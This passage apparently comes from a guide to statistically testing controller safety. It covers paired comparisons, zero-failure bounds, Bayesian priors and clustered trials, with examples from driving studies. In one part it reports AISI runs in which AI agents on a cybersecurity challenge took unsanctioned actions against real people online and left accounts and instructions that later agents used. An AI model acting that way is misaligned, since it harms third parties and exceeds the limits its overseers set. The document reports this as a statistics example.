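Every controller should face the same scenarios. If pedestrians react to the shuttle, they will walk differently in front of different controllers, but the developer can hold constant the rule by which they react and the random numbers that the rule uses. Those numbers need their own sequence, because if the controller draws from the same one, a single extra draw changes what the pedestrians do afterwards.

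The limits and the violation detector must also match. Suppose the developer takes the previous release's results from an old report that checked the distance every 0.2 s, but tests the new release with a check every 0.1 s. The new release may show more violations because the detector misses fewer. Rerunning the old release with the 0.1 s check fixes this.

The methods being compared can also have different information. In the robot-arm study, for example, the planner had access to the pillars' locations, but the learned controllers did not. Such a comparison is still useful, but the developer should disclose the difference.

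Tuning effort is the easiest condition to overlook. A developer who tries 20 settings of the new controller and one of the baseline gives the new controller 20 chances at a lucky result. Suppose all 20 settings have a violation probability of 2 percent, so each would average 6 violations in 300 runs. If each setting is tested on its own independently drawn scenarios, there is a 71 percent chance that at least one has two or fewer violations. The developer should give every controller the same number of attempts and the same computing budget, choose the best settings on one set of scenarios, and compare the chosen controllers on another.

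### A paired comparison on 300 scenarios

The previous release violated the constraint in 12 of the 300 scenarios and the new one in 3. Because both drove in the same scenarios, the developer can compare their outcomes scenario by scenario. In 2 scenarios, both releases violated the constraint.

| | New release: violation | New release: none |
|---|---|---|
| **Previous release: violation** | 2 | 10 |
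| **Previous release: none** | 1 | 287 |

The 289 scenarios in which the controllers had the same outcome do not favour either of them. In the other 11, the discordant scenarios, exactly one controller committed a violation. The new release committed it in 1 of these and the other controller in 10.

If neither controller were safer, each discordant scenario would be like the toss of a fair coin. The chance of at most one head in 11 tosses is (1 + 11)/2¹¹ = 12/2,048, or about 0.0059. A two-sided test also counts equally uneven splits in the other direction, which doubles the figure to about 0.012. This is the p-value, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the controllers were equally safe. The procedure is the exact McNemar test.

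If a developer compared 12 in 300 with 3 in 300 as unrelated samples, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.033. Pairing helps because it accounts for some scenarios being hard for both controllers. It also identifies the one scenario where only the new release failed, and an engineer should look at that run whatever the p-value is.

The calculation assumes that the scenarios are independent, so repeats of one crossing with different sensor noise would not count as separate scenarios. It also compares two trained controllers, and training with another seed might have produced a worse one.

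### Why "no significant difference" is not equal safety

Suppose the developer had used only 40 scenarios, with a violation by the new release alone in 4 and by the old release alone in 1. The two-sided p-value is 0.375, so the difference is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, even though the new release alone failed four times as often. If the new release had been the one that failed in all five of these scenarios, the p-value would still have been 2/2⁵, or about 0.06. For the same reason, a test with five or fewer scenarios can never find a significant difference between any two controllers.

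To support a claim that the new release is no less safe, the developer needs a non-inferiority test. Before the runs, the developer declares the largest increase in violation probability that would be acceptable. The new release passes if the upper bound on the increase, at 95% confidence, is below that limit. An approximate bound for paired runs is:

(b − c)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

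Here b is the number of scenarios in which only the new release commits a violation, c is the number in which only the old one does, and n is the total number of scenarios. Suppose the limit is 0.5 percentage points, and in 3,000 scenarios b is 16 and c is 14. The estimated increase is 0.07 points and the upper bound is 0.37 points, so the new release passes. For the test with 40 scenarios, the upper bound is about 16 points. The approximation is rough when so few scenarios have a violation by only one release, but that test clearly rules out very little.

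The limit on how much worse a new release may be needs a justification, just as the limit in a constraint does. If the old release commits violations in 1 percent of runs, a limit of 0.5 percentage points allows the new one 50 percent more violations. Small losses can also accumulate. With enough runs, ten releases in a row could each pass while being 0.3 points worse than the one before, leaving the shuttle 3 points worse overall. Keeping one early release as a permanent baseline would reveal the accumulated loss.

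### Merging onto a highway

*Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained to merge a simulated car onto a highway from a ramp. The controller includes a shield, which predicts where a proposed manoeuvre would lead and replaces the manoeuvre if it would cause a collision. Li, Yuan and colleagues ran 400 trials at each of three traffic densities. Their baselines include a classical planner, two standard learning methods (PPO and Dueling DQN), and versions of their own controller with some parts removed.

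Their text gives a collision rate of 0.05 in medium traffic and explains it as 2 collisions in 400 runs. But 2/400 is 0.005, which is also the rate in their results table, whereas a rate of 0.05 would mean 20 collisions. Converting the rates in their tables back to whole collisions gives these counts:

| Controller | Dense traffic | Medium | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full controller | 1 | 2 | 2 |
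| Without shield or multi-step learning | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| With shield, without multi-step learning | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| PPO | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Dueling DQN | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Classical planner | 5 | 4 | 11 |

Li and colleagues' method ties with PPO on collisions in dense traffic and with Dueling DQN in the other two traffic conditions, although they write that its collision rates are always smaller than the baselines'. The tables give only totals, so a reader has to treat the runs as unpaired. A result of 11 collisions against 2 is then unlikely to be luck (p is about 0.02), but 5 against 1 could easily be (p is about 0.2). The classical planner also merged between 1.0 and 1.4 seconds faster, so it traded some safety for speed.

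Versions of the controller with some parts removed are more informative baselines. Adding only the shield changed the collisions from 1, 2 and 2 to 4, 3 and 1, which is no evidence that the shield prevents collisions in the finished controller. The shield did reduce a separate risk score in dense traffic from 0.23 to 0.02, so it may have had benefits that collisions were too rare to show.

They count a run as a success only if the car reaches its goal with a total risk score below 0.5, so their success rate is close to a safe success rate. But they also report that more than 40 percent of the scores for Dueling DQN and another baseline are above 0.5, although those controllers have success rates of 87 percent or more. The two figures therefore cannot describe the same runs. Their human baseline is a person steering with keyboard arrow keys, and they compare speed and steering but not collisions.

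Li and colleagues decline to compare their collision rate with that of an earlier merging paper, which reported zero collisions, and call the comparison "not applicable". The earlier controller coordinated several vehicles, had a longer merging zone and reached zero only after careful tuning. Li and colleagues are right to decline, because 0 collisions in one environment and 2 in 400 in another do not show which controller is safer. Their suggestion that their own environment is harder also needs a common baseline. If the same classical planner collided much more often in one environment than in the other, that would be some evidence that the first is harder.

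### Human drivers as the baseline

Most people want to know whether a driverless car is safer than a human driver. Researchers cannot send thousands of people through identical traffic, so they compare crashes per mile. Most of their effort goes into making the two rates comparable.

In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles by Waymo, a robotaxi company, with a human benchmark. They built the benchmark from police-reported crashes and state mileage data, and matched it to Waymo's vehicle types, road types and locations. Waymo had 96 percent fewer vehicle-to-vehicle intersection crashes with a reported injury than the benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). The study appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, but Waymo supplied the mileage and its director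 of safety research is a co-author.

Kusano and colleagues also report no statistically significant disadvantage in any of 11 crash types. For rare types, this may mean very little. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a newer study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a Waymo crash rate with cyclists 1.19 times the human rate, based on three crashes. The confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so the true rate could be far below the human rate or more than three times as high.

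Teoh and colleagues have submitted their study to a journal, but it has not yet passed peer review. It is independent of Waymo, although it too relies on the company's mileage. The main obstacle was that companies and human drivers report crashes differently. During the study period, from 2021 to 2024, US rules required companies to report even trivial contact, while human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes of automated vehicles and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept the 159 for which the answer was "yes" or "maybe", and 64 of these involved a driverless Waymo.

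Waymo had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities and years had 4.06 per million miles, excluding freeways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet operate. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower overall, but the difference ranged from 76 percent lower in Phoenix to 3 percent higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes. Waymo's mileage was distributed differently across the cities from that of human drivers, but this barely affected the overall result. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's mileage there gives about 192 expected crashes, and Waymo's 64 is 67 percent fewer.

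*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) shows how easily a mismatched detector creates a false result. If every crash that led to a tow counts as serious, the share of serious crashes that involve reversing is about ten times as large for automated vehicles as for human drivers. But operators of automated vehicles tow their own cars whenever the automation cannot resume, whatever the damage. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, no reversing crashes remained in the serious group.

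Injury comparisons also need to match occupancy, because robotaxis often drive empty. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. Jang compared the share of crashes that caused an injury and found that empty vehicles accounted for about 42 percent of the apparent difference between automated and human-driven cars. Empty cars put fewer people at risk, which is a real benefit but not evidence of better driving.

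In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, points out that Waymo has mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Matching by road type only partly answers this objection. In Teoh and colleagues' data, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes, although the speed limit was missing for about a quarter of the human crashes. Liu would like to see designed experiments that control weather and road conditions, as shared scenarios do in a simulator.

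Two other objections concern what researchers are testing. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a safety claim should describe how much remote human staff help the cars. Waymo replies that an outside auditor found its remote assistance in line with industry best practice. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, suggests restarting the mileage count after every major software update. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026, but not all with the same version of its software. Restarting the count would be stricter, but would leave far fewer miles to support each claim. Waymo itself said that even the combined mileage available in January 2026 was too small to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

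The choice of human driver also matters. The average driver includes people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive, and Teoh and colleagues warn that a lower crash rate than this average does not make a system "safe". Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom* describes two stricter standards. One is a hypothetical driver who is always sober and attentive, which Waymo uses as an additional benchmark. The other is Koopman's "careful and competent" driver, who also adjusts to the context. A city can use the average to estimate what might happen if robotaxis replaced typical drivers, but the stricter standards are closer to what a passenger expects of a professional.

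In July 2026, Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* used the city's professional taxi and ride-hailing drivers as its baseline. Waymo still had fewer crashes with injuries, but it appeared to have more crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. The researchers later retracted the safety comparison because of discrepancies in the city's crash data and definitions, according to an editor's note on Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* (2026). Professional drivers remain a sensible baseline because robotaxis would replace them, but before a city uses this baseline, it needs to count serious crashes by the same definition for both fleets.

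## What zero violations in a given number of runs can show

The new release of the shuttle's controller violated its constraint in 3 of 300 scenarios. In a different 300 scenarios from the same distribution, it could easily have had one violation or none. With none, the developer would probably want to report "zero violations in 300 runs". To judge that report, a reader needs to know how often an unsafe controller would get the same result by chance.

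### The chance of a clean record

Let p be the probability that a run violates the constraint. The probability that a run has no violation is then 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning the outcome of one does not change the chances in another, these probabilities multiply, so the probability of no violations in n runs is (1 − p)^n. For example, a shuttle that violates its constraint on 2 percent of trips has a 90 percent chance of completing five trips without a violation and a 36 percent chance of completing fifty.

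The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven different models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. If each run had a 10/122 chance of such an action, or 8.2 percent, a tester would see none in a single run 92 percent of the time, none in five runs 65 percent of the time, and none in twenty runs 18 percent of the time.

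The 8.2 percent pools all seven models, and they behaved very differently:

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Chance that 20 runs are all clean at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 56% |
| Other five models | 44 | 0 | 100% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 18% |

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. It does not yet know how likely such behaviour is in other settings. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

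The 100 percent in the table is too optimistic because it is calculated as if the observed rate of zero were the true rate. Forty-four clean runs cannot show that the other five models would never do the same.

### Turning a clean record into a bound

The remedy is to ask which values of p would make a clean record surprising. The usual rule excludes every value for which n clean runs would happen less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that remains is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

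p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Runs, all clean | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | useless |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
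| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

One clean trip therefore rules out only very high violation rates. A shuttle that violated its constraint on 19 trips out of 20 would still have a 5 percent chance of a clean first trip. Five clean trips are still consistent with a violation on nearly half of all trips. The five AISI models had 44 clean runs between them, which puts the upper bound on the violation rate at 6.6 percent for that mixture of models, but not for each model.

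A developer who knows what claim they want to make can solve the same equation for n. The number of clean runs they need is ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), rounded up:

| Violation probability to show | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| below 1% | 299 |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| below one in a million | about 3 million |

Lowering the upper bound on the violation probability tenfold takes about ten times as many runs without a violation. Whether the bound is low enough depends on how often people use the system. If the shuttle makes 100 trips a day, a violation probability of 1 percent per trip means one violation a day on average, and 300 runs without a violation are only just enough to rule out a higher probability.

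The 95 percent describes how reliable the rule is. Suppose the true violation probability is 2 percent and the developer tests 300 runs. The developer will wrongly announce a bound of 1 percent only if all 300 runs are clean, which happens 0.2 percent of the time. The rule's worst case is a true probability just above the bound, where it fails almost 5 percent of the time. The 95 percent is not the chance that this shuttle's violation probability is below 1 percent. To calculate that chance, the developer would also have to specify how plausible each possible violation probability was before the test.

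The bound is an upper limit on the violation probability, not an estimate of it, and the true probability may be much lower. For example, a shuttle with a violation probability of one in 10,000 would complete 300 runs without a violation 97 percent of the time.

The rule keeps its 5 percent error rate only if the developer reports every batch of runs. Suppose the developer tests 300 runs, finds a violation, adjusts the controller and starts again with a new batch. If the adjustments do not help and p stays at 1 percent, each batch has a 4.9 percent chance of having no violations, and the chance of at least one such batch in 20 attempts is 63 percent. Restarting the count after an adjustment is right because the adjusted controller is a new one, but a reader needs to know how many earlier batches the developer discarded.

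Some software prints a two-sided 95 percent interval, which allows 2.5 percent error at each end. Its upper limit after n clean runs is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. For 300 clean runs that is 1.2 percent, compared with 1.0 percent for a one-sided limit, so anyone comparing two reports should check which limit each one uses.

### When some runs contain violations

The same reasoning works when the record is not clean. If k of the n runs contain a violation, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would happen exactly 5 percent of the time:

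Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing over i from 0 to k

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. The solution p is the Clopper–Pearson bound. When k = 0, only the first term remains and the equation becomes (1 − p)^n = 0.05 again. For larger k, there is no simple formula for p, but any statistics package can compute it.

The shuttle's new release had 3 violations in 300 runs, an observed rate of 1.0 percent. Using the Clopper–Pearson bound, the developer can say with 95 percent confidence that the violation probability is below 2.6 percent, but not that it is below 2 percent.

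A developer who expects an occasional violation can plan a test that allows one. Showing a violation probability below 1 percent then takes 473 runs, compared with 299 if none is allowed. The developer has to choose between the two plans before testing. A developer who plans for 299 runs, sees a violation and only then switches to 473 has two chances to pass, which raises the error rate above 5 percent.

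### Why "100% to 100%" is not a useful interval

The success rate is 100 percent after either one run or 10,000 runs without a violation, but the upper bound on the violation probability is 95 percent after one run and 0.03 percent after 10,000. Many developers add an interval because they know the percentage alone is not enough, but a common way of computing the interval fails when no run has a violation.

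The method is the bootstrap. A program draws n results at random from the n recorded results, putting each one back before drawing the next, and computes the success rate of this new sample. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the middle 95 percent of the rates as an interval. If no recorded run has a violation, no new sample has one either, so the interval is 100 percent to 100 percent, even with a single run.

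The bootstrap is reasonable for quantities such as average journey time, because a moderate number of runs usually includes both fast and slow trips. But resampling cannot produce an outcome that never occurred in the data. If a shuttle has a 5 percent chance of a violation on each run, 20 runs will all be free of violations 36 percent of the time. In those cases, the bootstrap interval excludes the true success rate of 95 percent. For the same 20 runs, the rule based on (1 − p)^n gives a success rate of at least 86 percent, a range that includes the true rate.

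The textbook formula for the uncertainty of a percentage has the same defect. It gives a margin of ±1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n) around the observed success rate q, where n is the number of runs. When q is 1, the margin is zero for every n.

### From runs to hours and miles

Because runs differ in length, developers of vehicles and aircraft usually state rates per hour or per mile. If violations occur at a constant rate r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT). Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on r of about 3/T. The shuttle's 300 clean runs, at six minutes each, total 30 hours, so the bound is 0.1 violations per hour. If the shuttle carries passengers for ten hours a day, this again allows up to one violation a day on average.

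Counting in smaller units, such as decisions instead of runs, does not strengthen the evidence. If the controller makes 10 decisions a second, the 300 runs contain 1.08 million decisions, and 3/n gives a bound of about 2.8 violations per million decisions. Each run contains 3,600 decisions, so this is still a bound of 1 percent per run. It is also wrong to treat the decisions as independent trials, because a controller that has not noticed a pedestrian will probably make the same mistake a tenth of a second later.

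In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, used the same conversion to show how long aircraft software would need to be tested. Their example system is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour mission. If it processes ten inputs a second, its failure probability per input must be below about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Such a system fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. Even with 10,000 copies tested in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too little data for a precise estimate. Demonstrating the rate at 95% confidence with no failures would take about three times as long.

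Road deaths are more frequent than that, but testing for them still requires enormous distances. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability, using a benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that showing with 95% confidence that the cars match this benchmark takes 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same answer, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover this distance.

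Kalra and Paddock expected existing fleets to take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the distances required. Waymo's driverless mileage has since come close to the smallest of these distances, sooner than they forecast. Their main argument still holds, because it concerned what a company could demonstrate before offering cars to the public, and Waymo built up its mileage largely by carrying passengers. Even driving the 275 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate is no higher than the benchmark.

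### Attempts to shorten the test

Simulation is the most promising shortcut, since a computer may need only a second to simulate a six-minute trip. With 1,000 processors, the shuttle's developer could complete 3 million runs in under an hour. Butler and Finelli were sceptical of faster testing. They calculated an expected testing time of 1.3 years, even for their very strict target, for a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each. But a flight control system receives at least ten inputs a second, and they expected such systems to use most of a computer's capacity, leaving little to run them faster.

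Computers have since become much cheaper. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their 1993 paper, which argued, as Butler and Finelli did, that no method could validate extremely high reliability in systems with complex software. They still think so for the most demanding requirements, but accept that developers can now run far more simulated tests. They think the main doubts then shift to the test harness, the software that sets up and carries out each run, and the test oracle, the code that decides whether the run passed.

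For the shuttle, the oracle is the program that checks g(x). Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a programming error stops it from ever detecting a violation. A broken oracle would report no violations in 3 million runs, so getting that result does not reduce the 1 percent chance that the oracle is broken. The developer would learn more by deliberately steering the shuttle too close to a pedestrian and checking that the oracle reports a violation.

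Littlewood and Strigini also correct a common misreading of their earlier paper, which other authors often cite for a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ each time a system has to act. They write that they set no such limit, and that it would be absurd to apply the same one to every system. What testing can show depends on how much of it a developer can do, but it still falls far short of the strictest targets. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, agrees that testing can put a bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but in practice not one low enough for systems such as aircraft electronics. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that even IEC 61508, an international safety standard that recommends statistical testing, acknowledges that it is very difficult to show extremely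 high reliability this way.

Each fault removed in testing should make the software more reliable, so another shortcut is to extend that trend to predict how reliable the current version is. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as programmers removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target. Testing becomes slower with every repair because the remaining bugs cause fewer failures, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

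A developer can also try to multiply small failure probabilities, which is correct if the failures are independent. If the shuttle's neural network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 and its emergency brake independently fails to react to one in 1,000, both should fail for one pedestrian in a million. But a network and a brake that rely on the same sensor may well miss the same pedestrian, so they could fail together more often than that.

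Butler and Finelli show how hard it is to test whether versions of a program fail independently. In one of their examples, a system contains three versions and fails when at least two fail together. Each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the versions failed independently, the system would fail about 3 times in 100 million hours. If it actually failed once in 100,000 hours, more than 300 times as often, a year of testing would still have a 92 percent chance of showing no joint failure. They also cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found many more joint failures than independence would predict.

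### Should engineering knowledge count?

After one clean run, the upper bound on the violation rate is 95 percent for every shuttle. Engineers have good reason to find this absurd. They know how quickly their shuttle can brake, they have tested its sensors separately, and they have watched earlier releases drive thousands of trips. Nobody who knew this would believe that the shuttle might violate its constraint on 19 trips out of 20. A method that ignores this knowledge wastes evidence and may lead a developer to spend weeks confirming what everyone already had reason to believe.

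The bound correctly describes what the runs alone exclude, but the engineers are right that a decision about the shuttle should use everything they know. One way to do this is Bayesian updating, which starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value of p was before the test. After n clean runs, the analyst multiplies the plausibility of each value by (1 − p)^n, the probability of n clean runs given that value, and rescales the result so that the total is 1.

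The simplest prior is uniform, which makes every value of p from 0 to 1 equally plausible. After one clean run, the plausibility of each value is proportional to 1 − p. The chance of a violation on the next run is the average of p under these new weights:

∫ p(1 − p) dp / ∫ (1 − p) dp = (1/6) / (1/2) = 1/3

If the analyst starts with a uniform prior on the violation probability p, the chance of a violation on the next run after n clean runs is 1/(n + 2). That is one in 3 after one run, one in 7 after five, and one in 302 after 300. After 300 clean runs, there is a 95 percent probability that p is below 0.99 percent, which is almost exactly the bound without a prior. A Bayesian analysis with a uniform prior therefore still cannot show from a few clean runs that violations are rare.

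The engineers will object that a uniform prior is not their view either, because it implies an even chance of a violation on the first run. They could choose a prior that favours small values, with plausibility proportional to (1 − p)^999. After one clean run, this prior gives a 95 percent probability that p is below 0.30 percent, far below the original bound of 95 percent. But this prior is the distribution that someone who started with a uniform prior would reach after 999 clean runs. The engineers have therefore counted their knowledge as 999 clean runs and added one real one. This is legitimate if their knowledge is worth that many runs, but they have to show that it is.

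### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few engineers could defend the exact shape of such a prior. They might be able to defend one statement, for example that they are 90 percent sure that p is at most one in 10,000. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from one expert's claim of this kind. They expect expert judgement to remain part of safety arguments, because much of the uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. Conservative Bayesian inference combines such a statement with test results. It considers every prior that agrees with the statement and reports the least favourable answer.

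Suppose an engineer has confidence θ that p is at most ε, and wants to show that p is at most a larger value b. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the remaining 1 − θ just above b. A controller only slightly worse than the claim is the hardest kind of bad controller to detect, because it produces clean records most often. After n clean runs, the confidence that p is at most b is at least:

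θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − b)^n]

With ε at one in 10,000 and b at 1 percent, the developer needs this many clean runs to reach 95 percent confidence:

| Confidence before the test that p is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 517 |
| 50% | 296 |
| 80% | 157 |
| 90% | 76 |
| 95% | 0 |

Without any prior, the developer needed 299 clean runs, although the 95 percent means something different in that case. An engineer who is 50 percent confident beforehand needs three fewer runs, while a sceptic who is only 10 percent confident needs more than the standard rule requires. A prior greatly reduces the number of runs only when the engineer is already close to the confidence the test was supposed to provide.

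A strong prior and a moderate test can still achieve much more together than either does alone. Suppose an engineer is 99 percent sure that p is at most one in 100,000. Before any test, the worst-case chance of a violation on the next run is just over 1 percent, because the controller could violate a constraint on every run if the engineer is wrong. After 300 clean runs, the worst-case chance falls to about one in 45,000, because the runs have ruled out most of the ways the engineer could have been badly wrong. But the 99 percent did not come from the runs, and a critic who is only 50 percent sure would get a much higher worst-case chance from the same runs.

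The developer therefore needs evidence for θ from outside these test runs, since counting the same runs twice would exaggerate the result. Earlier releases could provide it. If nine releases from the same team all had a violation probability of at most one in 10,000, a uniform prior on the team's success rate gives the tenth a 10/11 (91%) chance of meeting the same standard. But to show at 95% confidence that even one of those releases met it, the team would have needed about 30,000 runs of that release without a violation. The new release must also resemble the old ones, which is doubtful for learned controllers, since changing only the training seed can make a large difference.

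Good engineering practice is another possible source, but its effect on θ is hard to quantify. Littlewood and Strigini complain that users of IEC 61508 still cannot agree on what reliability a developer may claim for following its recommended practices. Mathematical proofs raise a similar problem because nobody collects data on how often "proved" properties turn out to be false.

For very small probabilities, even a confident engineer needs many runs. If the engineer is 90 percent sure that p is at most one in 10 million and wants 95 percent confidence that it is at most one in a million, the conservative method requires about 830,000 clean runs instead of 3 million.

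## Repeating trials across seeds and scenarios

The bounds for a clean record depend on n, the number of independent trials. The shuttle's developer could collect 10,000 runs by testing one controller in 10,000 scenarios, by training ten controllers and testing each in 1,000 scenarios, or by running one controller through each of ten crossings 1,000 times with different sensor noise. If every run is clean, setting n = 10,000 gives an upper bound of 0.03 percent for all three experiments, but they support very different claims.

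### What n must count

In the formula (1 − p)^n, n counts independent draws from the population that the claim covers. The right unit therefore depends on the claim:

| Claim | One trial |
|---|---|
| This controller rarely violates the constraint in the declared scenarios | one newly drawn scenario |
| This training method rarely produces an unsafe controller | one complete training with its own training seed |
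| This controller copes with sensor noise at this crossing | one evaluation seed |

A time step, like a single decision, is not a trial for any of these claims.

Suppose the developer trains ten controllers, each with a different training seed, tests each in 1,000 scenarios and sees no violations. If the developer releases one of them, the upper bound on its violation probability is 0.30 percent, based on its own 1,000 runs, because the other 9,000 tested other networks. Pooling all 10,000 runs gives a bound of 0.03 percent, but only on the average violation probability of the ten controllers. That average would matter to an operator who used all ten equally often.

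A claim about the training method also covers controllers that nobody has trained yet, so n is the number of trainings, which is 10. A training counts as unsafe if its controller violates a constraint in the 1,000-run test. If none of the ten trainings is unsafe, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the share of trainings that are unsafe is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 percent. Lowering the bound to 10 percent takes 29 trainings with none unsafe, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299.

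Many developers can avoid this expense by testing each new controller before they release it. But developers who plan to retrain the shuttle's controller every month without repeating the full test need the claim about the method, and so do researchers who call a training method safe.

### How much information clustered runs carry

Runs that share a controller form a cluster, and so do runs that share a crossing. Each run scores 1 if it contains a violation and 0 if it does not. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the scores of two runs from the same cluster. It is 0 if the outcome of one run does not help predict the outcome of the other, and 1 if all runs in each cluster have the same outcome.

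If a cluster has m runs and each score has variance σ², the variance of their total is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ². The second term comes from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs, each of which adds a covariance of ρσ². Independent runs would have only the first term. Dividing the whole expression by mσ² gives the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

The number of runs divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, the number of independent runs that would estimate the average equally well. With ten controllers, 1,000 runs each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 100.9, so the 10,000 runs carry the information of about 99. The developer could divide the same 10,000 runs differently:

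| Controllers | Runs of each | Effective sample size at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 99 |
| 100 | 100 | 917 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,263 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Adding runs of the same ten controllers hardly helps. With 10,000 runs each, the effective sample size rises from 99.1 to 99.9, and it can never exceed 100.

Using n = 99 in the formula for a clean record gives an upper bound of about 3 percent on the average violation probability of controllers from this method. This bound is approximate because the design effect describes the variance of an average, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no violations. An example shows that the approximation is reasonable. Suppose 26 percent of trainings produce a controller that violates the constraint in 13 percent of its runs, and the rest produce controllers that never violate it. Then ρ is about 0.1 and the average violation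 probability is 3.4 percent, yet there is about a 5 percent chance that ten trainings would all produce controllers that never violate the constraint.

The developer cannot estimate ρ from a record with no violations, because all the scores are the same. They could estimate it from earlier releases that had violations, if the new releases resemble them. Otherwise, the cautious choice is to count clusters, which amounts to assuming ρ is 1 and gives the bound of 26 percent.

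### Ten trainings of the same method

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* uses this design, with ten training seeds and 1,000 test runs of each controller. In one task, a simulated vehicle follows a path that swings 2.5 m to either side, but it must stay within 1.8 m of the centre. In the other, a quadrotor drone follows a vertical loop that rises to 3.5 m, but it must stay below 3 m. Following either path perfectly would violate the constraint, so a controller has to give up some accuracy to stay safe.

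Two of the baselines are standard constrained reinforcement learning methods. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) restricts each training update so that the expected cost stays within a budget. SAC-Lagrangian penalises cost and raises the penalty while the cost is over budget. A third baseline uses a large fixed penalty for violations.

| Method | Task | Safe runs out of 10,000 | Interquartile mean of the ten controllers | Worst violation |
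|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | vehicle | 64.2% | 73.7% | 76.94 m |
| CPO | quadrotor | 70.0% | 83.3% | 2.41 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | vehicle | 30.0% | 16.7% | 1.03 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | quadrotor | 58.6% | 64.3% | 1.79 m |
| Large fixed penalty | vehicle | 100% | 100% | none |
| Large fixed penalty | quadrotor | 99.9% | 100% | 0.004 m |
| New method | both | 100% | 100% | none |

The interquartile mean averages the results of the middle half of the controllers. With ten controllers, common software drops the two best and the two worst. The interquartile mean is a sensible summary of typical performance because one unusual training run cannot distort it. But it leaves out the worst controllers, which matter most for a safety claim.

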